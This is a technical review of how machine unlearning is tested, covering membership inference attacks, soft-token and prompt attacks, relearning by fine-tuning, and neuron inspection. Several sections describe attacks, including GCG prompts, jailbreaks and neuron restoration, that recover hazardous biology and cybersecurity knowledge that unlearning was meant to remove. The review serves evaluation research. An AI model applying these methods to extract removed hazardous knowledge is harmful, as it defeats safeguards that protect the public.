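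Some choices still need thought, such as U-LiRA's assumption that the scores follow a normal distribution, which an unlearning method can break. Hayes and colleagues constructed an example in which the scores after unlearning form two humps, with almost the same mean and variance as the single hump for models that never saw the record. The normal curves fitted to the two sets of scores are then nearly identical, and the attack is right only about 58% of the time, so a tester who ran the standard code would have reported fairly good protection. When they fitted a flexible curve that follows the shape of the data, accuracy rose to nearly 80%. For one real CIFAR-10 picture, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%.

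The number of comparison models also matters, and papers that name the same attack use very different numbers. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) divides its models into 128 comparison models and 128 targets, again on CIFAR-10. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports U-LiRA results based on three unlearned and three retrained models. A standard deviation estimated from three normally distributed scores is typically off by about half its true value, compared with about 6% for 128 scores. The attack accuracies in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* ranged from 67.7% to 98.3%. The lowest was for the paper's own method, and the paper describes this result as strong resilience to adaptive attacks. But 67.7% is well above the 50% expected if unlearning succeeds, and a better-calibrated attack might be more accurate.

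A tester also has to decide which records to attack. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, argue that randomly chosen text makes the test too easy to pass. Because text is repetitive, a language model trained on many film reviews will often respond to a new review as if it had been trained on that one too. Reviews chosen for deletion are then hard to distinguish from unseen ones even before unlearning, so an attack's failure to separate them afterwards is only weak evidence that unlearning worked.

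Their version of the test, U-LiRA+, plants records whose labels no model would predict by generalising, such as an enthusiastic film review labelled "negative". The developer trains the model on half of these records and then unlearns them, leaving the other half out of the training data. Du and colleagues report that an attacker could still identify more than 70% of the unlearned texts with an error rate below 0.1%. This shows that the methods fail on some records, and a person with an unusual record has the same right to deletion as anyone else. The figure doesn't describe a typical customer's emails, because mislabelled texts are close to a worst case.

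Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, make a similar complaint about random records. They also criticise evaluations for relying on averages and for incomplete comparisons with retraining. Their framework, RULI, uses likelihood tests to measure how closely the unlearned model's behaviour on each record matches that of a retrained model, and how much the unlearned model reveals to an attacker about whether the record was in the training data. They found higher attack success against leading methods than earlier evaluations had suggested. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) lists RULI and U-LiRA as per-example attacks, alongside several studies that still test whole populations.

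### Why large language models get weaker tests

The per-record test needs hundreds of models, and retraining a leading language model even once is usually too expensive. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. At that price, training 256 models, the number used in their CIFAR-10 experiment, would cost more than $25 billion. They could test PaLM 2 only because the records to delete came from a small fine-tuning set, so every comparison model could start from the same finished base model. This approach doesn't work for records in the original training data, such as someone's blog.

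A larger group led by the same researcher measured what the full procedure can achieve (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*). They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. They tested ordinary membership inference, without unlearning, and used 128 comparison models for each main attack. Doubling that to 256 improved the result by only 0.2%.

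They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack rates a randomly chosen training record as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen unseen record. Guessing gives 0.5. Across six model sizes, each trained with a single pass over the usual amount of text for its size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Attacks that don't use comparison models need less computation, but they often do little better than guessing in controlled tests. Earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 for some of these attacks, but used text published after the model's training as the unseen group, so the attacks may only have been recognising newer text.

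These low figures limit what a deletion test can show. If the best attack scores 0.55 before unlearning, a score of 0.50 afterwards is almost no evidence that anything has changed. Repetition makes membership easier to detect. For a model with 44 million weights, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through its data, but 0.744 after two passes through half as much text. PaLM 2 went through its small fine-tuning set 15 times, which probably helps explain why U-LiRA worked so well on that model. Results on fine-tuned models may therefore overstate how easily an attacker could identify a typical web page from the original training data. An AUC is also an average over records, so a few may be badly exposed even when it is low.

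*Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, December 2025) introduced the benchmark PrivUB. It was designed to compare attacks under common conditions, because each new attack had tended to perform best in the setting its inventors chose. PrivUB covers 21 attacks and defences, ten unlearning methods and eleven datasets. But its membership test for deleted text uses only one fairly small language model, GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights, and attacks that compare the model before and after unlearning. PrivUB applies the per-record test LiRA only to retained data, on the image classifier ResNet-18.

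An attack can be much more accurate if it compares a model's answers before and after deletion. On CIFAR-10, a basic attack that could query only the original model was right about 50% of the time, while one that compared the labels given by the original and updated models was right 94% of the time. Qian and colleagues had carried out the deletion by retraining, so the updated model had never seen the deleted pictures, but the change between the two versions revealed them. This is a danger if an attacker saved the old model's answers, but it belongs to a different threat model from U-LiRA's and is not evidence that the deletion was incomplete.

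Most tests on language models now treat the forget set as a group. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU's invented authors, using an attack that looks for abnormal behaviour in the model's answers. RMU leaked membership by this measure, as expected of a method that tends to produce gibberish when it recognises a topic. NPO leaked little but lost too much performance on the retain set. The score is again an AUC for the whole group, so it cannot show which deleted authors would be easiest to identify.

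Even a group test needs checking before anyone relies on it. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned two models with about 1 and 1.5 billion weights, then retrained each from the same base without the forget set. A valid membership test should give an AUC near 0.5 for the retrained models. On a benchmark of scientific abstracts it gave about 0.47 for both, but on a benchmark of books it gave 0.122 and 0.257. The deleted and unseen books came from different collections, and the test was partly picking up differences between the collections. When they drew the unseen books for the second model from the same collection as the deleted ones, its AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523.

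They then judged approximate unlearning methods on the abstracts with the smaller model. To pass, a method had to bring the AUC close to 0.5, shift the model's loss on the forget set at least half as far as retraining did without changing the loss on the retain set much, and keep the model's predictions on other text nearly as good as before. None of the tested versions of gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB met all these conditions. In one comparison, four of the seven strengths of gradient ascent brought the average AUC near 0.5 and would have passed a test of membership alone, but they multiplied the model's perplexity on retained text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, by at least 12.

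This check needs a few retrained models rather than hundreds, so a developer who fine-tunes on customer data could run it. It does not replace a per-record attack, though. Gulati and Wunder average one fixed score over the forget set, so a method could pass and still leave a few people's records easy to identify. They also acknowledge that stronger or adaptive membership attacks might still succeed.

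## Can an attack make successful unlearning look like failure?

A weak attack or a badly chosen setting makes unlearning look better than it is, but an attack can also make unlearning look worse than it is. The attack may teach the model the removed material, or be powerful enough to make any model print any text. Such an attack would succeed even if the developer had removed everything, so its success is not evidence that knowledge remained.

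### Forcing an answer with soft tokens

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. Someone who has the model's weights can choose these numbers directly, producing a "soft token" that need not correspond to any word. An optimiser can adjust the numbers gradually until the model gives a chosen answer, which is easier than searching for text that has the same effect. Earlier studies had used this method to recover supposedly unlearned answers and concluded that the unlearning was shallow.

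Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried the attack on models that had nothing to recover. They compared an original Llama-2 that had never seen TOFU's invented authors, a copy fine-tuned on them, and copies that were then made to forget some of them, using seven different methods. For each question, they trained soft tokens until the model gave the right answer, adding more whenever the search failed. The fine-tuned model needed 2.95 soft tokens on average, the original needed 3.07, and the unlearned models needed 3.06 to 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Llama-3 gave similar results.

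The number of soft tokens varied so much between questions that this comparison could have missed a modest difference. In a second, more convincing experiment, Chen and colleagues trained soft tokens to make a model produce random strings of characters, which no model could have learned or guessed. One soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400, although they had to restart some searches.

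A rough count shows how this is possible. A string of 150 characters, each drawn from 94 possibilities, contains

$$150 \log_2 94 \approx 983 \text{ bits}.$$

An ordinary token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so a prompt made of such tokens would need about 66 of them to specify the string. A soft token for Llama-2-7B consists of 4,096 numbers, which is more than enough to encode a whole answer. The attacker must know the answer before the search starts, and the search can store it in the soft token. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), therefore describes such recoveries as false positives.

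An attack that always succeeds will still give the correct result when unlearning has failed. Chen and colleagues also tested a published model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter. Soft tokens extracted the answers, but so did questions rephrased by hand in the model's chat format. The rephrased questions contained no hidden answers, so their success is much better evidence that the unlearning had failed.

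### Do ordinary prompts and fine-tuning also add information?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, extend the objection to the two most common kinds of attack. One of their targets is the adapted prompt that Łucki and colleagues used to raise RMU's biology score from 29.9% to 53.9%. A natural defence of that result is that one short string can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions. Feng and colleagues calculate that it could. A string of 100 tokens holds about 1,500 bits, while specifying the right option for 55% of 1,300 questions takes

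$$1300 \times 0.55 \times \log_2 4 = 1430 \text{ bits}.$$

The string's length therefore does not rule out injection. But the search that produced the string would also have had to put the answers into it, and Łucki and colleagues ran that search on only six questions. The search did compare the RMU model's activations with those of the original Zephyr, which could answer the other questions, but only on the text of those six. The prompt is still much more likely to have uncovered knowledge in the RMU model than to have supplied more than a thousand answers.

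To support their argument, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers, then used that model and seven questions to search for a prefix. When they put the prefix in front of the questions given to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prefix supplied knowledge from outside the model. However, the original model may have known more biology than it could express as an answer letter, and the prefix might only have helped it with the format. Feng and colleagues could have separated these explanations by repeating the search without the memorised answers, but they report no such comparison.

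Feng and colleagues have stronger evidence about fine-tuning. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, a small model that came out before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although facts about one invented author should not help with questions about another. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to spurious correlations in the data. The model scored above 45% before this training, which suggests that many answers were easy to guess. There are ten questions about each author, so if some were used for training and others for testing, the model could have learned facts that helped it on the test.

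If a tester fine-tunes an unlearned model on TOFU's retain set and the model's score on the forgotten authors rises, the training may have taught it to guess better. Three of TOFU's creators, including Feng, are among those making this criticism.

### How the question format changes the verdict

The adapted prompt looks much less effective when the model has to write out its answers. Feng and colleagues scored the same RMU model by answer letter and on written answers. The prompt recovered 70% of the lost accuracy by answer letter, as before, but only 32% on written answers, where the original model scored 59.7%, the RMU model 10.6% and the RMU model with the prompt 26.3%. Łucki and colleagues had tuned the prompt on multiple-choice questions, so tuning it for written answers might recover more.

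The results of fine-tuning attacks also depended on the scoring method. Both RMU and NPO models tended to return to the original accuracy when scored by answer letter. They recovered less, especially the NPO models, when the answer was taken to be the option whose full text the model assigned the highest probability.

Feng and colleagues then used a program that, for each question, searches for a short addition to the prompt that makes the model answer correctly. The table shows how often it succeeded on 100 biology questions, under three definitions of a correct answer.

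| What counts as success | Original model | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right letter beats the other three | 98% | 93% | 86% |
| The right letter is the most likely next token of all | 90% | 42% | 47% |
| The model writes out the right answer | 31% | 25% | 43% |

Both methods seem to have failed almost completely by the first definition and to have achieved something by the second. By the third, the answers look easier to extract after NPO than before it. The figures in the last row come from only 100 questions and have standard errors of four to five points, so the differences between them are weak evidence. The first row is also weak evidence, because the program has access to the right letter and only needs to push the model towards one of four, which takes two bits of information.

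Results on chemistry help interpret the second row. Nobody had tried to remove chemistry from these models. By the same definition, the program succeeded on 90% of chemistry questions with the original model and 92% with RMU, but only 47% with NPO, the same as in biology. NPO's low figure for biology therefore probably reflects general damage to the model's ability to answer by letter.

Feng and colleagues propose that an evaluation should add as little information to the model as possible and cover the different ways people will use the model. They suggest giving each attacker a stated "injection budget", though they admit that their own measures of injected information are rough. They also recommend comparing the length of a prompt with the length of the text it produces. If an ordinary prompt of five tokens makes a model recite a passage of a hundred, most of the passage must have come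 from the model. This is a strict test, and a model that passes it may still know the material.

These experiments covered two unlearning methods, and they don't show that RMU succeeded after all. Łucki and colleagues also restored its score by training on text without the hazardous material, and the calculation about prompts does not explain that result.

### Scoring the attacker on facts it never saw

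Deeb and Roger designed a test that lets the attacker train the model freely without teaching it the answers. The developer chooses a set of facts to remove, none of which anyone could guess from the others, and splits them at random into two parts. The attacker may train the unlearned model on one part, $T$, and the score depends only on the other part, $V$. Since learning $T$ should be no help with $V$, any knowledge of $V$ that returns must have been in the weights. A good unlearning method $U$ keeps the following quantity low:

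$$\max_{\text{Attack}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\Big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights and the expectation is over different splits. Because of the maximum, the attack should be as strong as the tester can make it. Training on $T$ can expose hidden knowledge of $V$ because the developer applied the same method to both parts. If the method only made the model unwilling or unable to answer such questions, undoing this for $T$ will often undo it for $V$ too.

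They tried this on Llama-3-8B with four sets of facts:

- Years contains major events of the twentieth century and the year of each.
- The MMLU set uses exam questions sorted into ten categories with little in common. Five of the categories are for forgetting and five for keeping.
- WMDP-Deduped contains 785 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, chosen to overlap as little as possible.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random birth years, which the model first has to learn by fine-tuning.

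The attacker trained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. Deeb and Roger tested RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. They removed the facts using plain sentences, then attacked and scored the model with multiple-choice questions, so a method could not pass by suppressing one format. The main results come from models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set.

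Every method failed on the three sets of facts from the model's original training. After the attack, accuracy on the unseen facts was at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same training. This ratio, the paper's recovery rate, is higher than the recovered share. Even when RMU was made aggressive enough to cut accuracy on the retain set to 25%, the attack recovered much of the knowledge of the held-out years.

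For the invented birthdays, the ratio was again high for RMU, but it was below 35% for the other two methods, close to what guessing would produce. Either these two methods had removed most of the birthdays or they had hidden them in a way that this attack could not undo.

### What the independence of the facts rests on

The argument depends on $T$ containing no information about $V$. For the birthdays, Deeb and Roger could check this directly by running the attack on a Llama model that had never learned them. The best accuracy was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. Luck could account for most of this difference. They tried six learning rates, kept the best of six checkpoints for each run, and scored only 157 questions at a time, so even random guessing would be expected to produce a best score of roughly 30%.

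Deeb and Roger could not run the same check on the other sets, because Llama had learned those facts in its original training and no copy without them existed. For those sets, independence depends on how they chose the questions. The original WMDP was unsuitable because it contains near-duplicates, such as two questions about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. They removed similar questions automatically, along with questions that test a skill, and then read the closest remaining pairs. In the Years set, the options are often only a few years apart, so a general sense of history helps little.

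A small mistake in the data had earlier reversed one of Deeb and Roger's conclusions. In the first version of the Random Birthdays dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and the attack recovered the supposedly unlearned birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the attack could no longer recover most of the information from the models unlearned with gradient difference or wrong answers. The reason is not obvious, since a second, different birth year should mislead the model.

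They also checked that the test could detect knowledge known to be present. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts had to remain in the weights. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the forgotten birthdays from 98% to 35%, and the attack quickly brought it back to 83%. Accuracy was 82% on other birthdays the model was meant to keep, so the attack recovered about as much as anyone could expect.

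The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, undoing this for $T$ might not recover $V$. It is also hard to divide a skill such as programming into parts so that learning one doesn't help with another.

Later studies have adopted versions of this design. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) trains unlearned models on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tests them on the rest. Accuracy on those remaining questions was zero before the attack and recovered substantially after it. The training and test questions are separate, but they may still draw on related facts, as the Jeep questions did. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* applies Deeb and Roger's test to Years and WMDP, and compares methods after equal amounts of forgetting. This matters because the rise in accuracy during an attack depends partly on how low accuracy was at the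 start.

### Running the same attack on a model that never knew

When the material can't be divided into independent facts, a tester can attack a second model that never learned it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small models trained for the purpose. One had learned English and Korean and was meant to forget Korean. Another had learned only English. The researchers trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two models' outputs were almost identical, then trained both on Korean for 500 steps.

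Any model will learn some Korean from Korean text, so improvement alone would not have shown that unlearning had failed. But the formerly bilingual model improved much faster than the one that had never known Korean. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the English-only model, was about as slow as the model it imitated. The formerly bilingual model had therefore kept something useful in its weights, even though its behaviour before the attack showed almost no sign of it. Learning speeds followed the same pattern when the skill to forget was multiplication and division.

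This control is practical on TOFU because a retrained reference model takes only a short round of fine-tuning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes a reference model in its test of training models on the forgotten authors again. Models unlearned with its method relearned the authors more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than the reference model. *BLADE* (2026) also trains unlearned models on the TOFU forget set, and two of the methods it compares do very poorly. Any model would learn about the authors from such training, so only a comparison with a reference model could show how much knowledge was left. *UNO* (2025) applies the same control to images, giving an unlearned image generator and a retrained one the same 20 forgotten examples. For membership tests, *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) verifies that its attack does no better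 than chance on a retrained model.

An invented example shows how much the control can matter. Suppose a model scores 70% on a biology test, and unlearning lowers this to 30%. A tester attacks the unlearned model by training it on biology text, in three attacks of increasing strength. As a control, the tester repeats each attack on a comparable model that never learned biology and also starts at 30%.

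| Attack | Unlearned model | Apparent recovered share | Model that never knew | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | 38% | 20% | 31% | 7 points |
| 1,000 examples | 54% | 60% | 50% | 4 points |
| 20,000 examples | 68% | 95% | 67% | 1 point |

The fourth column shows that nearly all of the recovery under the strongest attack is new learning. Without that column, the unlearning would seem to have failed almost completely. The weakest attack gives the best evidence that something was left, because the other model learned almost nothing from its ten examples. The one-point difference in the last row doesn't show that the removal was complete, since by then both models have learned most of what the test covers.

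This complicates the advice to tune an attack until it succeeds. A tester or program that keeps the highest-scoring settings will tend to select attacks that teach, because teaching raises the score. Choosing the settings that produce the largest difference between the two models would work better. More attempts also give more chances of a lucky high score, so the second model needs as thorough a search as the first. If the tester reports the best of 40 runs on one model and a single run on the other, part of the difference will be due to chance.

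O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on data filtered to remove hazardous biology, which makes it the closest comparison to a model that never knew the material. Its scores stayed low through 10,000 steps of training on biology papers, which suggests that models learn this material slowly. A model unlearned with RMU regained almost all of its score after five training examples, so it is very unlikely that it was learning the material anew, although the two experiments used different models and data.

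Training on unrelated text is a less demanding safeguard when no second model is available, but testers have to be careful about what counts as unrelated. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the recovery after training on harmless text to sentences structured like the forgotten ones. Such text can uncover hidden answers without containing them, but in a benchmark as regular as TOFU it might also teach a model how to guess. The same paper notes that, ideally, this training would not improve a retrained model's performance on the forgotten material.

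Prompt attacks also need controls. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a framework for models that handle pictures and text, treats attackers who already know the answer as a separate case. One of its attacks uses a picture that contains the request for the forgotten information but not the answer. For this attack, the framework reports results on matched control examples alongside the success rate.

A damaged model can also distort the comparison. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) warns that a model may seem to resist relearning only because unlearning has damaged it more generally. Such a model might learn more slowly than one that never knew the material, and a tester who looked only at the difference in speed could mistake the damage for removal. Training both models on an unrelated new subject would show whether they can learn equally well.

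## Can standard test suites or a look inside the model replace tailored attacks?

Designing an attack for each unlearning method takes expert time, and repeating the attack on a model that never knew the material takes more. A standard test suite, a published list of attacks that anyone can run unchanged on any model, would avoid most of that work. Inspection, which means looking inside the model for the removed knowledge instead of trying to extract it, might do the same. Researchers published large tests of both ideas in 2026.

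### Eight kinds of prompt on TOFU

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, asked whether models that pass TOFU's own test can also withstand a suite of prompt attacks. They trained a Llama model with three billion weights on all 200 of TOFU's invented authors, then applied six unlearning methods. Two of the methods only add material to the prompt. On the task of forgetting 20 authors, these two methods' Forget Quality, TOFU's measure of similarity to a retrained reference model, fell almost to zero. The researchers therefore attacked only the four methods that change the weights: RMU, NPO, SimNPO (which simplifies NPO's loss) and AltPO (a relative of NPO that also trains the model to give plausible false answers).

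The suite has 40 questions about two authors the model was meant to forget, each asked in eight ways. Some prompts claim special authority or give the model a role to play, and others turn the question into a hypothetical, a multiple-choice item or a passage to complete. A second language model writes the prompts and rewrites those that fail. The rewrites respond to the answers received but use no information about how the unlearning method works, so this is still a fixed attack. A third model, trained on TOFU, scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the reference answer it reveals. Any score above 0.2 counts as a successful attack.

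| Method | Forget Quality | Attack success, average of eight kinds | Attack success, most effective kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 95.0% |

The average was 87.5% for what Gupta and colleagues call the "unprotected base model", presumably the model that had learned all the authors and not yet unlearned any. They write in their summary that methods with Forget Quality above 0.91 leaked in 72.8% to 84.3% of cases, but the 84.3% figure is for RMU, whose Forget Quality was only 0.765. The three methods above 0.91 leaked in 72.8% to 75.3% of cases.

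In one published example, the NPO model reproduced a 27-word reference sentence about an author's parents and writing style word for word, although the prompt contained none of it. The model could not have guessed that sentence, so it must still have had some of the knowledge, and a claim that NPO had removed everything about these two authors would be false.

The percentages are much less certain because the scoring model makes mistakes. One of the researchers read ten answers without seeing their scores and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. The SimNPO model said an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist, when the reference answer was a florist and a game developer. That wrong answer scored 0.739, while the NPO model's word-for-word sentence scored 0.629. Another answer revealed the right fact but added so much padding that it scored 0.190 and counted as a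 failed attack.

Moving the threshold would not solve this, because the scores of right and wrong answers overlap and any threshold would misjudge at least two of the ten. Gupta and colleagues also point to a correlation of 0.924 between the scores and ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with the reference. But the false answer about the parents shares most of its wording with the true one, so both measures may be wrong in the same way. This matters most for AltPO, which is designed to produce plausible false answers. The ten answers were chosen for variety and are too few to estimate how often the scoring is wrong.

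Even a correct answer may be a guess. In the paper's main example of recovery, the SimNPO model correctly answered that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model not trained on data about him might well have given the same answer, because his surname suggests it. Gupta and colleagues report no attack on a model trained without data about the two authors, even though Forget Quality already requires such a reference model.

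The missing figure could change the result considerably. Suppose the suite succeeds on a share $g$ of its attempts against a model that never learned the authors. The share of SimNPO's original leakage that remains, beyond guesses and scoring errors, is then

$$\frac{74.7 - g}{87.5 - g}.$$

If $g$ is zero, 85% of the leakage remains, compared with 53% if $g$ is 60 and 27% if it is 70. Rewriting failed prompts tends to raise $g$, because each new attempt is another chance for a lucky guess.

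There is some evidence that guessing does not explain most of the leakage. Easily guessed questions should leak from every model, but scores for the same question and kind of prompt correlated only weakly across methods (−0.02 to 0.29). Random variation in the prompts and scoring would also weaken these correlations, so the evidence is not conclusive.

It is also unclear how much the attacks contributed. In one of the eight kinds, the question is asked almost directly, and this succeeded between 77.5% and 82.5% of the time, more often than several of the more elaborate kinds. Forget Quality compares probabilities, whereas the suite scores written answers, so part of the contrast between their results may come from the different measures. Scoring answers to the original questions in the same way would have separated the effect of the attacks from the effect of the measure.

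The same four models appeared to leak very little on another test, in which Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven languages without adversarial wording. Only 33 of 1,116 answers, or about 3%, counted as leaks. But on this test they counted a leak only when ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, exceeded 0.3. The leak rate was 10% in German with every method and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The rates depended on the language and hardly at all on the method, which suggests that the measure was responsible for much of the pattern. For instance, word overlap would miss a correct answer in Arabic if the reference were in English.

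### Two suites, two verdicts on RMU

Gupta and colleagues found that RMU leaked the most. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* reached the opposite conclusion after testing five unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B with WMDP++, an extension of WMDP. The suite includes enhanced GCG, the prompt attack that Łucki and colleagues adapted to RMU, as well as two jailbreaks that need no access to the weights. It also puts related passages or solved questions before each test question to see whether they bring the knowledge back.

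WMDP++ reports the highest accuracy that any of its attacks reaches, so including weak attacks can't lower the reported figure. The table gives the biology results. Before unlearning, Llama scored 69.1% on the hazardous questions and 60.1% on MMLU, and Zephyr scored 65.9% and 58.7%.

| Model and method | Plain questions | Best attack | Recovered share | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 7% | 40.2% |
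| Llama, ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 44% | 53.9% |
| Llama, NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 62% | 49.0% |
| Llama, SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 79% | 37.1% |
| Llama, OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 84% | 53.8% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 14% | 57.6% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6% | 54.1% | 70% | 52.8% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3% | 51.7% | 65% | 42.3% |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | 45.6% | 41.4% | below 0% | 47.4% |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 47.4% | 47% | 52.7% |

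RMU and SimNPO look equally successful on Llama when tested with plain questions, but the suite's attacks recover 79% of what SimNPO removed and only 7% of what RMU removed. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* concludes that RMU is significantly more robust than the other methods.

Earlier work on the same kind of model contradicts this. Łucki and colleagues recovered 70% of the lost biology score when they used enhanced GCG on a Zephyr model unlearned with RMU, but the best attack in WMDP++ recovered only 14%. The two RMU models may differ somewhat, and the WMDP++ search used different questions. RMU's lead over the other methods also depends on a suite that attacks the model only through its input text. The suite leaves out attacks that edit activations or train weights, which had worked best against RMU.

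On Llama, damage to the model explains part of RMU's good result, since the model's MMLU score fell by 20 points. After RMU removed cybersecurity knowledge instead of biology, the model scored 26.6% on the hazardous questions with or without an attack, which was the suite's best result for robustness in cybersecurity. But the model also scored only 23.0% on MMLU, so it was guessing on general questions too.

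WMDP++ does include a test for narrower damage. It has 100 safe questions in each subject, which GPT-5.2 wrote to closely resemble the hazardous ones. The original models answered nearly all of these correctly. RMU lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by only about one point, but accuracy on the safe biology questions fell from 98% to 47%. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions but not the biology ones, so some biology questions may be flawed.

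The SimNPO result on Zephyr shows a simpler limitation of the suite. Every attack in it produced a lower score than asking the question plainly. An attacker would ask plainly, so the worst case for that model is at least the plain-question score of 45.6%, not the 41.4% listed.

The creators also had to drop Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a well-known attack in which one language model writes and improves prompts for another. The text PAIR added often contained clues or partial answers, so a correct reply could have come from the prompt. Adding solved questions from WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test, carries a similar risk because some of its questions are near-duplicates. Gupta and colleagues reduced this risk in their suite by using an attacking model that had never been trained on TOFU.

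A fixed suite can therefore refute a claim of removal, as long as the attack did not supply the answer and a model without the knowledge fails the same test. It can also screen out poor methods before anyone spends time on a tailored attack. A pass means only that the attacks in the suite failed, and it will mean less as developers learn to design methods that resist the published attacks. The ranking of methods is also unreliable, since RMU came last in one suite and first in the other. The two suites used different models and tested different knowledge, but a developer choosing a method could easily have seen only one of them.

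### Inside 23 unlearned models

Examining a model directly might reveal hidden knowledge that attacks miss. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap examined public models that had been trained to forget cybersecurity using various methods. They did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which published it on its Alignment Science Blog in November 2026.

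They first scored WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions in a new way, comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the full text of each answer rather than to the answer letters. According to the news site Infobae, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, although their standard scores had fallen towards the level of guessing.

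This test needs only the model's output probabilities, so it is another fixed test, and it is easy to run. It can't catch everything, and the choice of scoring can raise or lower the result. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models, scoring by full text showed less recovery than scoring by letter.

The figure of 14 may also be partly due to luck. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* reports a score of 44% for the original Llama-3-8B on these questions. If a model with that score guessed at random whenever it did not know the answer, about four in ten of its correct answers would be lucky. An unlearned model may keep the habits behind those guesses, such as favouring an answer that sounds technical, without any remaining knowledge of cybersecurity. Running the same test on a model that never learned the subject would show how much guessing contributes to the score.

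Shone and Dunlap then looked at individual neurons. In the layers they studied, a neuron computes one number from the text so far, its activation, and uses it to scale a fixed vector that it adds to the model's running internal state. If $h$ is that state, $a_i(x)$ the activation of neuron $i$ on text $x$, and $\mathbf{w}_i$ its fixed vector, then one layer of neurons changes the state to

$$h' = h + \sum_i a_i(x)\,\mathbf{w}_i.$$

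Unlearning can therefore disrupt an answer by making a few activations very large, even if most other terms in the sum barely change.

The methods with the best standard scores seem to work this way. Infobae reports that, after unlearning, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text but stay weak on other text. These strong activations act as noise and disrupt the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input switches on. RMU's trigger words on Zephyr worked in much the same way.

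Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR appear to calculate the right answer in their middle layers, and the last layers then suppress it. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes neurons that were already active on all kinds of text and became 3 to 50 times stronger, or hundreds of times stronger with TAR. Because these neurons are not specific to the unlearned material, the damage also affects harmless text.

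This matters for Łucki and colleagues' suggestion that NPO removes more than RMU does. If an NPO model still computes the right answer before suppressing it, its low score is not a sign of deeper removal. But the new evidence comes from cybersecurity and from other implementations of NPO, so it does not prove that NPO left the biology knowledge in Zephyr intact.

### Putting a few neurons back

To test whether these changes caused the low scores, Shone and Dunlap reversed some of them. Each model had about 460,000 neurons. In several models, restoring a few dozen to their state before unlearning was enough to make some of the suppressed answers rank first again, 凤凰网 reports. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, according to Infobae.

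Restoring neurons also puts back part of the original model, and perhaps some of the facts with it. The comparison with randomly chosen neurons only partly rules this out, because if unlearning had hardly changed most neurons, restoring those would have no effect, whatever they contained.

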